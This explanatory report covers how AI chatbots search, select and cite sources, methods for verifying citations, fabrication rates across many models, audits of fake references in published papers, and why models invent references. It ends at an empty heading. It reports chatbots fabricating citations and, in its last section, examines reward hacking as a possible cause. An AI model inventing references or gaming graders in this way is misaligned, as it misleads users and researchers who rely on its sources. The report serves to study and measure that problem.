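# How AI Chatbots Choose, Judge and Cite Sources

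## How a chatbot comes to name a source

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known general-purpose chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek, run on large language models. People ask them about almost anything, including matters on which experts or the public disagree, and the answers often cite sources such as journal articles or government pages. These sources may be sound, but some do not exist, some do not contain the claim attributed to them, some come from untrustworthy sites, and some are studies too small to be conclusive. Which of these faults to expect depends a good deal on whether the source came from the model's training or from a search.

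### References from memory

A large language model is a neural network, a huge mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that generates text by predicting what comes next. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes how developers build one. They start with an enormous collection of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). The network predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts its numbers to reduce the error. Developers then train it further on example answers and on people's rankings of rival answers, so that it responds to requests. When a user asks a question, the model writes its answer one token at a time, predicting each from all the text so far.

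Model memory is what a model can produce from its training without looking anything up. The word "memory" is slightly misleading, because training leaves behind only adjusted numbers, not a file of articles the model can open and copy from. If a user asks for a paper with its author, year, title and page numbers, the model produces those details as it produces everything else, by adding tokens that would plausibly come next in that kind of text. A reference from memory is therefore a prediction of what a reference on the subject looks like. Sometimes the prediction matches a real reference because the training text repeated that reference many times.

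A chatbot can name a source that does not exist. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of sorting customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a nonexistent 2010 article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume number and a page range. Some of the surnames belong to real researchers, the opening of the title comes from a real paper and the journal's name from another, and the model made up the rest. When Niimi then tested the model on computer science, it reproduced papers with more than about 1,200 citations almost word for word and did much worse on obscure ones. A casual spot check can therefore mislead, because the famous papers a reader recognises are the ones the model is most likely to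 get right.

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist, like the RFM article. Of Niimi's 100 computer-science references, 17 were fabricated. A metadata error is a wrong author, year, journal or identifier in a citation to a real work. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction because the two faults need different checks.

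### What happens in a web search

Retrieval means fetching documents, from the web or a chosen collection, and giving them to the model before it answers. The model still predicts one token at a time, but the text it continues now includes those documents. Türkoğlu describes an early experiment in which Lewis and colleagues gave a model a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and asked it about world leaders. It got 70% right for the leaders of 2016 and 4% for those of 2018. Using a different copy changed the model's answers without retraining it. Retrieval can therefore correct a model's outdated memory, but it can also supply outdated or mistaken documents.

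*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed account of how chatbots come to name sources on the open web. ("Agents" here are models that choose when and how to use tools such as a search engine.) The researchers collected 171,264 conversations that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek exported and donated. They also gave the same 1,000 user prompts to one model from each of the four companies in a controlled experiment. All four models were released between February and May 2026.

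A chatbot first decides whether to search or answer from memory. Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, lists what should prompt a search: recent events, current prices or statistics, facts about people and organisations that may have changed, or a direct request to look something up. Claude answers from memory on established facts and the fundamentals of science. Neither list mentions whether a question is disputed. A user who asks about a long-running scientific controversy may well get an answer from memory, since the subject is old and the facts change slowly.

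Models differ widely in how often they search. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The instructions each company gives its model explain part of the gap, but apparently less than half. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the more restrictive search instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made under the same instructions. The subject also makes a difference, with ChatGPT searching far more often for questions about travel than for questions about health.

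More searching did not reliably produce better answers. The researchers had another model grade factual accuracy on a five-point scale, with search on and off, for the prompts on which each model had chosen to search. With search on, GPT-5.3-chat's score rose from 2.81 to 3.50, while the score of Claude, which searched most, fell from 3.41 to 3.29. These grades are rough. In a check of 30 samples, the grading model came within one point of the human verdict on factuality 67% of the time. Claude's small drop should therefore not carry much weight, though its lack of improvement after so many searches is harder to dismiss.

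Next the model writes its queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search partner "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after receiving the results, a narrower query such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". In the donated conversations, the average number of queries per prompt ranged from 1.8 on Claude to about 4.6 on Grok. Most prompts were longer than 20 words, while almost all queries were shorter than 15. The queries leave out much of the user's wording, and the user usually never sees them. On a disputed question, the change in wording can skew the results, because a query about the dangers of a treatment will tend to bring back different pages from a query about its effects.

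The search engine then returns a short list, and the engines behind the four chatbots do not draw on the same web. Ten sites supplied 21% of all the results that ChatGPT received and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube were prominent on both, but missing from the leading sites for Claude, where programming sites ranked high. From this list the model cites a fraction, as the figures from Amani and colleagues show:

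| Chatbot | Prompts searched, of the same 1,000 | Results per answer (users' conversations) | Links cited per answer (users' conversations) | Share of results cited (users' conversations) | Links cited per answer (experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 140 | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude | 825 | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% | 8.2 |
| Grok | 766 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek | 584 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% | no figure |

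The averages range from about one link per answer to about eight. Grok's two averages, 0.7 and 5.7, differ eightfold, so it is risky to generalize about how a company's chatbot cites. The users' conversations and the experiment involved different versions of the model and different surrounding software.

The cited pages came from more highly ranked sites than the search results as a whole. Amani and colleagues call these sites "more authoritative", which overstates what they measured. They used the Tranco list, which ranks sites by popularity, so Reddit and YouTube rank much higher than a specialist medical society. Their result shows that chatbots favour well-known sites, but not whether those sites are accurate.

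The chatbot writes its answer last. In a worked example from Anthropic's guide, a user asks for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model sends the query "claude shannon birth date", receives a Wikipedia page, and writes a sentence giving the date and the place, Petoskey in Michigan. The sentence comes with the page's address, its title and a quotation of up to 150 characters. The quotation in the example gives the date but breaks off before mentioning Petoskey. The full page presumably gives the birthplace, but a reader who looked only at the quotation could confirm only the date.

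Gaps of this kind are common in longer answers. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and checked each for support. The link directly after a claim supported it 30% to 46% of the time. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page. These claims probably came from model memory, and they scored lowest for factual accuracy. Links can also come from memory. About 5% of the links that ChatGPT cited were not among its search results. An answer with links usually mixes these sources, and its layout does not show which parts came from which.

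Many chatbot answers appeal to an authority without including a link. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined about 369,000 chatbot answers from 2023 to 2025 that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Of these, 31.9% contained phrases that appeal to research, reports or experts, and 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The saved conversations may have lost some links that users saw on screen, and chatbots search more now than they did then. Even so, chatbots in this period used phrases like "studies show" far more often than they named a specific source.

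### Five questions about a cited answer

Anyone who wants to judge such an answer, or to build a system that gives better ones, has five things to find out:

- Does the cited work exist?
- Does it contain what the answer attributes to it? This is claim support.
- Can its publisher, site or author be trusted to get facts right? This is source reliability.
- How firmly does the study support its conclusion, given its design, its size and its risk of bias? This is evidence strength.
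- Does the answer describe the whole body of evidence fairly?

A chatbot can describe a real article accurately and still leave the reader with a wrong belief. In an invented example, someone asks whether standing desks relieve back pain, and the chatbot replies, "Yes. A 2021 trial found that standing desks reduced back pain by 40%", with a link to an article in a journal of occupational health. The article exists and reports that reduction, and the journal has competent reviewers and corrects its mistakes. An evaluator who checked only these things would give the answer full marks. But the trial followed 24 volunteers for four weeks, and all of them wanted a standing desk and got one. Without a comparison group, there was no way to separate the effect of the desk from the effect of hoping it would work. The chatbot also left out a systematic review, a study that gathers all the research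 on a question by a stated method and assesses it together, which found little or no benefit across a dozen larger trials.

The chatbot could also have described the evidence fairly while citing a fabricated reference, for example by replying that small trials report a benefit and most larger ones do not. If the 40% in the real article had referred to neck stiffness, the answer would have failed on claim support, even though the article exists and is in a good journal.

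The evaluator checks that a study exists before assessing its design, because existence is usually easiest to check and nobody can assess a study they can't find. Whether the answer describes the evidence fairly comes last, because the evaluator can't judge that from the cited works alone and has to know what the answer left out.

### Three kinds of contested question

A fair description of a disagreement depends on why people disagree. When competent researchers have found different things, or the research is too limited to decide, a chatbot should explain the disagreement and how strong the evidence is on each side. When the science is settled but the public dispute goes on, as with the claim that vaccines cause autism, it should give a plain answer and perhaps mention why some people doubt it. Presenting the two camps as equals would be false balance. When people accept the same facts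 but disagree about values, as many do over assisted dying, a chatbot can set out the considerations and the relevant facts, but no citation will settle the dispute.

Anthropic makes a similar division in its published guidance on Claude's behavior. It asks Claude to offer multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is missing, and to be factually accurate on politically sensitive topics. This is the right way to structure a policy, but the model still has to work out which situation it is in.

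Search results can disagree even when there is no real dispute. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues had experts sort 458 questions by how the pages found for each one disagreed. Some disagreements were only apparent. Pages gave different totals for the countries that recognise same-sex marriage because they were published at different times, and whether public transport beats driving depends on the city. The researchers put all real disagreements in a single class, "conflicting opinions or research outcomes", which includes both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" They expect a chatbot to answer both with a neutral summary of the viewpoints. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) keeps the merged class.

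The instruction is reasonable for the question about human nature. It is not enough for the one about paracetamol, because a neutral summary could give a trial of 30 people the same weight as one of 3,000. The scheme suits settled science even less. Cattan and colleagues include a class for misinformation, where the chatbot should disregard the inaccurate page, but only five of the 458 questions fell into it, and the example they print is about the release date of a television series. When retrieved pages argue both sides of a question that researchers settled long ago, they can look exactly like pages about an open question. Telling the two apart requires knowledge of the research as a whole, which ten search results may not contain.

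Many questions are also of more than one kind. Whether a city should add fluoride to its water depends on how much decay it prevents, whether it does harm at the doses used, and whether a council may treat everyone's water without each person's consent. Studies provide evidence about decay and harm, with different degrees of certainty, but not about whether consent is needed. An answer that cites a dental trial for the whole question has therefore covered only part of it.

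## Checking that a cited work exists

Real publications leave records in catalogues and indexes, so an evaluator can check a citation mostly by looking it up, without knowing anything about its subject. The evaluator must still judge how closely a citation has to match a record, and what to conclude when no index contains a match. Researchers have made these judgements differently, which is one reason the fabrication rates they report vary so widely.

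### From title to verdict

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and five colleagues describe a complete procedure in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026). It has five steps:

1. Search for the title in several indexes, since each of them omits some real works. Topaz and colleagues used PubMed (the US government's index of biomedical research), Crossref (where publishers register articles), OpenAlex (an open catalogue covering all fields) and Google Scholar.
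2. Set a threshold for similarity. They ignored capital letters and punctuation, then calculated a ratio from 0 to 1: twice the number of matching characters, divided by the combined length of the two titles. A ratio of 0.90 or more made a record a candidate, and a person reviewed every candidate.
3. Resolve the identifier, which means looking up the code and seeing where it leads. The code is usually a DOI (digital object identifier), which publishers assign to articles, or a PubMed identifier. It must lead to the work named in the title.
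4. Compare the journal, the year and the authors with the record. The names had to match the real author list in order, by surname and first initial. A citation could shorten the list with "et al.", but a correct first author followed by invented colleagues was an error.
5. Sort the result into one of four categories. A reference is verifiable if the title belongs to a real work and at least one identifier leads to it. It is a partial match if the title is real but no identifier leads to the work, and fabricated if no index has the title. If the model refused to give a reference, the response counts as declined.

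The human review in step 2 is necessary because different papers can have nearly the same title. For example, the invented titles "Standing desks and back pain in office workers: a randomised trial" and "Standing desks and neck pain in office workers: a randomised trial" have a similarity ratio of 0.97, well over the threshold, but would describe different trials.

Looking up a reference's DOI is no substitute for searching for its title. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested DOI lookups on a collection of real and deliberately corrupted references. The lookups caught only 22% of the corrupted ones, some of which carried a working DOI that belonged to another paper. More than half of the real references had no DOI to check. A dead DOI is also weak evidence that a reference is fake, because one wrong digit is enough to break the DOI of a real article. The workflow for teachers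 in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) immediately flags a reference if its DOI does not resolve. That is a reasonable prompt to look further, but it would be unfair to treat it as a verdict on a student.

Checking only the title does not detect invented authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, found 17 references that combined a real title with at least some invented authors.

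Some researchers combine the fields into one score. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted a reference as real if it scored at least 80. Under this rule, a reference with a perfect title but the wrong authors and year scores 60 and counts as hallucinated, while Topaz and colleagues would class it as a real work with metadata errors. Either rule is defensible, but they produce different hallucination rates from the same answers. Evaluators who record each field separately can apply whichever definition they need later.

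A cited work may also exist even if a search doesn't find it. It may be a book chapter, a report or an article in a journal that the indexes do not cover. Naser had a model with web search re-examine 75 citations that the scoring had classed as hallucinated, and 8 turned out to be real.

### The problem of false alarms

Several free programs now carry out these checks automatically. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references that they had already checked by hand. Seventy-one were sound and 33 had problems, from an incorrect DOI to a work that nobody could find.

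| Program | Bad references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The programs that caught nearly all the bad references also flagged about half of the valid ones. Often the program had misread the reference in the PDF, or its databases did not include the work. The sample is small and comes from only three documents, so the ranking of the programs could easily change, but there were too many false alarms to attribute to chance.

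Language models used as checkers also raise false alarms. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the share of sound references wrongly flagged ranged from 4% for the plain DOI check to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.2. With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more of the bad references (97%, up from 84%) but also wrongly flagged more of the sound ones (48%, up from 41%). It tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

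How much this matters depends on how common fabrication is in the material. Claude Opus 4.7, working without databases, caught 91% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15% of the sound ones. If a journal runs it on 1,000 references of which 10 are fabricated, it will flag about 9 of the fabrications and about 152 real works, so roughly one flag in 18 will be correct. If the 1,000 references come from a chatbot that invents half of them, it will flag 453 fabrications and 77 real works, so about 85% of its flags will be correct.

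Kim and colleagues got their best results by running a rule-based program first and passing only the uncertain cases to a language model. This caught 99% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. They built the program alongside the test, so they treat the result as an upper limit. Even at those rates, most of the flags in the journal example would be wrong, and someone would have to check each one by hand.

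### Asking 26 models for a missing reference

Topaz and colleagues applied their procedure to 26 models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply the missing reference in full, including an identifier. Repeated runs with two versions of the prompt gave the researchers 24,518 responses to classify.

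The models fabricated the reference in 55.4% of responses and gave a verifiable one in 30.9%. Another 12.0% of responses were partial matches, and 1.7% were refusals. In one partial match, a model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

Fabrication rates varied widely by model, from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral that never produced a verifiable reference. When the study included models of several sizes from one developer, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. The five models released in 2026 had a rate of 35.3%, compared with 55.4% for all models. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many small and old models the researchers included.

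Even among verifiable references, only 51.7% had the right authors, though 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year. When the authors were wrong, the model had usually named the first one correctly and invented the rest. An evaluator who checked only the title, journal and year would miss most of the errors. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field, compared with 31.8% for the 2026 models.

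Models that were equally good at finding papers could differ greatly in how well they described them, as Topaz and colleagues found:

| Model | Responses with a verifiable reference | Verifiable references with correct authors | Responses correct in every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
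| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% | no figure |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% | no figure |

Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references in only 10.2% of requests, but it declined 52.1% of them, responding that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. At those rates, it would answer 479 of 1,000 requests and fabricate 102 references, or 21.3% of those it gave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of requests and declined less than 3%, so at most about 13.4% of the references it gave were fabricated. Opus 4.8 therefore has a lower fabrication rate than Sonnet 4.5 per request but a higher one per reference given.

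Someone given a reference by one of these models wants to know the fabrication rate per reference. An organisation that answers thousands of requests may care more about how many fabrications it sends out in total, and has to decide whether avoiding some of them justifies the refusals. An evaluation should report both rates and the share of requests declined. Without that share, readers can't tell whether a model reached a fabrication rate of nearly zero by refusing almost everything.

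The models in the study had no web search, so the results describe references produced from memory and are a poor guide to chatbots that search the web.

The other difficulty is the choice of passages. In 50 of the 69, the reference that the researchers removed was a fabrication they had found in an earlier audit of published papers. The sentence it was supposed to support may have no real source, so the best response might be to decline, and a model that tries to supply a reference anyway may be more likely to invent one. Topaz and colleagues adjusted their results for the mix of passages, with little effect, but the adjustment kept the proportion at 50 to 19, so it cannot show how the models would have done on ordinary passages alone.

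However, the scoring was generous in another way, because it counted any real paper as verifiable, whether or not the paper supported the passage. A model could therefore always avoid fabrication by naming a well-known article on a related subject. The 55.4% is probably too high as an estimate for everyday requests, although nobody can say by how much. This objection applies less to the finding about authors, which concerns only references to real papers.

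### When the chatbot can search

Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot as people use it, with web search available, in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*. Five medical students each asked ChatGPT 70 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and requested references. Of the 2,736 references they received, 7.13% were fabricated and only 49.34% were correct in all seven fields that the students checked. Of the 350 answers, 28 had a reference list with no mistakes.

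The 7.13% figure is uncertain. The researchers did not record when ChatGPT searched the web, so some of the references may have come from memory. They also counted a study as fabricated if PubMed did not index it, which would include some real works. One student checked each reference, and nobody checked the student's work. Still, the result suggests that references need checking even when a chatbot has web access.

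A search may find the right paper without giving the model a clean record to copy. For *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 real papers with search turned on. They gave the models each paper's title and authors (only the first author if there were three or more) and asked for a complete entry in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. They got 92.7% of fields right for famous papers but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Fame should have made much less difference if the models had simply been copying what they found.

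Chatbot developers have a fairly clear remedy: once the system has identified a paper, it should take the bibliographic details from a database instead of letting the model write them. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this by fetching the official record for each paper and having the model revise its entry to match. The share of entirely correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision rarely introduced errors into correct fields.

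### Fabricated references in published papers

Bove reported in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (2026) that an AI tool Topaz used to polish one of his papers added a reference that did not exist, and the journal queried it. This gave him a personal reason to look at the published literature. He and his colleagues then audited about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026.

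CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how researchers looked up the PubMed identifier attached to each reference and compared the record with the details in the paper. If a mismatch remained after several filters, they searched for the title in the four indexes they later used to test the models. If no index had it, they classed the reference as fabricated.

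They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The rate had risen to one in 458 by 2025, and early 2026 was worse still, with one in 277 over the first seven weeks. Most of the affected papers had one or two, but in one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Review articles, which other researchers and doctors rely on for an overview, had a rate 57% higher than other papers.

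Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited a similar number of papers and reached a far larger total. They examined 111 million references in PubMed Central and in arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three collections of preprints (papers that authors post before a journal has reviewed them). They estimate 146,932 fabricated references for 2025 alone.

The inclusion of preprints explains only part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central alone for August 2025, twice as many as the Lancet audit counted in more than three years. They read a tenth of the archive's recent papers and evidently scaled up from that sample to get the monthly figure. Their rate for PubMed Central is 0.27%, or about one reference in 370. The Lancet audit's figures for late 2025 work out at about one in 7,700 of the references checked, a rate some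 twenty times lower.

Much of the difference probably comes from which references each team could check. HealthDay (2026) reported that the Lancet audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. Authors seldom type these identifiers, because publishers' software usually adds them by matching each reference to PubMed. An invented article has no PubMed entry to match, so most fabrications would be excluded. The audit would catch one only if the software, or the author's chatbot, had attached another paper's identifier. A reader made this argument in a comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. The argument is good, but nobody seems to have counted the fabrications among the excluded references.

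The two teams also measured differently. Topaz and colleagues counted individual references and filtered out doubtful cases. In a validation check, 91% of the references they flagged were fabricated, but Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that they did not estimate how many they missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about its methods.

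Zhao and colleagues estimated the overall rate of fabrication without judging individual references. They searched for every title and measured the share that had no match. Some titles went unmatched even before chatbots existed, because of misprints or gaps in the indexes, so the researchers subtracted that earlier rate. If 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, for example, they would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references were fabricated. This method covers references that have no identifier, but if anything else made real works harder to find after 2022, it would count some of those works as fabricated. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until then, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

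The larger estimate may also be too low. The method counts a real title with invented authors as a match. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar lists several papers that cite it, even when Google Scholar has no record of the work itself. The figure of 4,046, minus about 9% for false alarms, is best read as a minimum for the references that the Lancet team could check. The estimate of 146,932 is a better guide to the scale of the problem, but its margin of error is unknown, and it is based on the assumption that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

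Neither audit can show that a chatbot produced any particular reference. Paper mills, companies that sell fraudulent papers, also invent references. But both teams found a steep rise in fake references from mid-2024, and that timing points to chatbots. Zhao and colleagues also found higher rates in the fields where authors appear to use AI most in their writing.

These audits matter for checking chatbots because chatbots search the published literature and evaluators check citations against it. Peer review removes few of the fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit, according to a statement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works. Google Scholar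 lists a growing number of works only because other papers cite them. An evaluator who finds such an entry learns only that somebody has cited the title before, perhaps with the help of the same chatbot. To confirm that a work exists, the evaluator needs the publisher's page, a library record or the text itself.

### Why the rates do not form a trend

The best-known figures on fabrication are from April 2023. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 subjects, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They searched for all 636 cited works and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%.

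These numbers are now history, since both models are long out of date, and they can't be combined with other figures to show a trend. GPT-4's 18%, the 35.3% for the models of 2026 and the 7.13% for ChatGPT with search are not evidence that fabrication doubled in three years and then fell sharply.

The tasks were too different to compare directly. Walters and Wilder let the model choose what to cite on a broad subject, so it could draw on well-known books and articles. Topaz and colleagues asked for one reference to fit a narrow biomedical passage, and often there may be no real source that fits. Even small changes in the request matter. Naser found that asking for "recent and influential" references produced a fabrication rate 19 percentage points higher than asking for "seminal and foundational" ones.

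The definitions differed too. Walters and Wilder accepted a work as real only if both the title and the authors matched or nearly matched. Under that rule, a real title with largely invented authors could count as a fabrication, while Topaz and colleagues would call it verifiable. This may partly explain why Walters and Wilder found author errors in only 6% of GPT-4's real references, while Topaz and colleagues found them in almost half. Rao and Callison-Burch got different results from the same set of answers depending on the matching rule. Their models got the authors right 90.7% of the time if only the first author's surname had to match, and 79.6% if all the surnames did.

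The early studies reported very different fabrication rates even when they tested the same version of ChatGPT. Walters and Wilder list three other studies that used GPT-3.5, with rates of 47%, 69% and 94%, though the last came from only 18 references in geography. If one version can produce rates that far apart within a few months, a 20-point difference between two models in two different studies is no evidence that either is better. Bernstein and colleagues found a rate of 7.13%, slightly below the 7.9% that an earlier team reported for ChatGPT-4o mini on similar questions, but they warn readers not to take this as an improvement.

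Comparisons within one study are much safer than comparisons across studies, because the models answer the same prompts and their references are checked with the same matching rule. The fall in 2023 from 55% for GPT-3.5 to 18% for GPT-4 was a real difference on that task. A newer model from the same company is not always better. On Naser's prompts, GPT-5-mini fabricated 11.4% of its references, compared with 45.3% for the older GPT-4o-mini, but Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 fabricated 56.8%, compared with 48.8% for the older Haiku 3.5.

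To measure progress over several years, researchers would have to give new models the prompts from an old study and apply the same rules. Walters and Wilder published their 42 topics, their instructions to the model and all 84 reviews, so repeating their study would be straightforward. Researchers would need to run it twice, with and without search, to separate what the models have learned from what they can now look up.

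## Why models invent references

A chatbot that can't recall a suitable paper often makes one up instead of saying so. Researchers have two main explanations. According to the memory explanation, the training text mentioned the work too rarely for the model to learn its details, so the model makes up plausible ones. According to the incentive explanation, developers train models to produce answers that people and automatic graders like, and an answer with references looks better than one without, whether or not anyone checks them. Both could be true, but they lead to different predictions and remedies.

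### What models remember

If memory is the problem, models should do worst on rarely cited papers and obscure subjects. Niimi's test of GPT-4.1, described earlier, supports the first prediction. Of the 100 computer-science references, 15 were entirely correct, and 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong. Among the real papers, the model reproduced the details of highly cited ones more accurately, with a correlation of 0.75 between the logarithm of the citation count and the reference's similarity to the true record. According to Niimi, the model began to switch from piecing references together to recalling them when a paper had about 90 citations. Citation counts stand in here for how often a paper appears in the training text, which outsiders can't inspect.

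The model learned some parts of a reference before others. It got titles and first authors right fairly early, but co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. This makes sense, because people discussing a paper online usually mention its title and first author and leave the rest to the reference list. Similarly, Topaz and colleagues found that models often name the first author correctly and invent the others.

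The year of publication was unrelated to how famous the paper was. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from the period when the subject was most active. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, since it asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four faulty records in Niimi's error analysis have that year, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022.

Models can miscite even very famous papers if the papers resemble each other. When GPT-4.1 cited a paper on generative adversarial networks, a method of producing images, it listed the right authors but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". No such paper exists. The lead author had written two papers with nearly identical titles, and other researchers had written reviews of the subject. The model seems to have merged them.

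The correlation covers only real papers, since an invented one has no citation count, so it is better evidence about errors in real references than about when a model invents a whole work. Comparisons between topics are more useful for understanding invented works. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders in June 2025. They found that it had fabricated 6% of its references on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which is less well known and less studied. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the differences between topics matter more than the rates themselves.

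The same study also compared general reviews with reviews of a narrower topic, treatment delivered by app or online. On the narrower topic, fabrication rose from 17% to 46% for binge eating disorder but fell from 32% to 24% for body dysmorphic disorder. Linardon and colleagues generated only one review of each kind for each disorder, so a second run might have given quite different results. They also asked for at least 20 references each time, and the model may have run out of relevant papers to cite on online treatment of body dysmorphic disorder, which has had fewer than about a dozen trials.

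Larger tests show the same pattern as the comparison of disorders. In Naser's study of ten models, the models fabricated 27% of references in artificial intelligence and language processing, whose papers are mostly free online, and 50% in structural engineering, whose papers are mostly behind paywalls. Naser also put each request to the same model three times. Of the references that appeared in only one run, 29% were real, compared with 89% of those that appeared in at least two. A model tends to repeat references it has learned, whereas the ones it invents differ from run to run. Running a request several times is therefore an easy way to filter references, though about one in nine of those that pass will still be fake.

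Recent papers are particularly hard for models to cite correctly, because the training text mentions them rarely or not at all. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models without web access to support 144 claims. When the prompt required references from a specified period, typically the last five years, the share the researchers could confirm as real fell from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. Their matching was strict and left many references undecided, so the drops are more informative than the percentages themselves. Nearly all the references were dated within the required period, which shows that the models followed the date instruction but invented papers to fit it.

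Asking for more references did not always lower the confirmed share. When Zhao, Tang and Qian asked for a broad survey with eight references instead of a paragraph with five, that share rose to 48% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 9% to 2% for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 14B. A survey lets the model choose well-known works, and Claude could presumably cite enough of them correctly from memory.

Memory therefore explains much about which references a model gets wrong, but not why the model makes up a reference when it can't recall the real one.

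### What people reward

The incentive explanation concerns post-training, when a model is trained further on example answers and on rankings of rival answers. If the people or programs ranking the answers favour those with references but don't look the references up, the model is rewarded as much for an invented reference as for a real one. This would be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure was supposed to capture. Grading that gives no credit for admitting ignorance would also encourage invented references.

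Some evidence suggests that people reward citations without checking them. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users choosing between answers from models with web search preferred those with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as ones that supported its claims.

Other readers slightly prefer answers with fewer citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers had made between answers to scientific questions. After allowing for length and content, an answer with many more citations than its rival (one standard deviation more) was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. The 102 researchers did like citations to be spread over a variety of sources. Hou and colleagues also tried four language models as judges. With one of them, a model trained specifically to grade answers,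 extra citations reduced an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points.

So post-training may reward or discourage including many references, depending on who or what grades the answers. Both studies used answers based on documents found by search, so neither shows how graders treat references that a model invents from memory.

### Naboulsi's experiments

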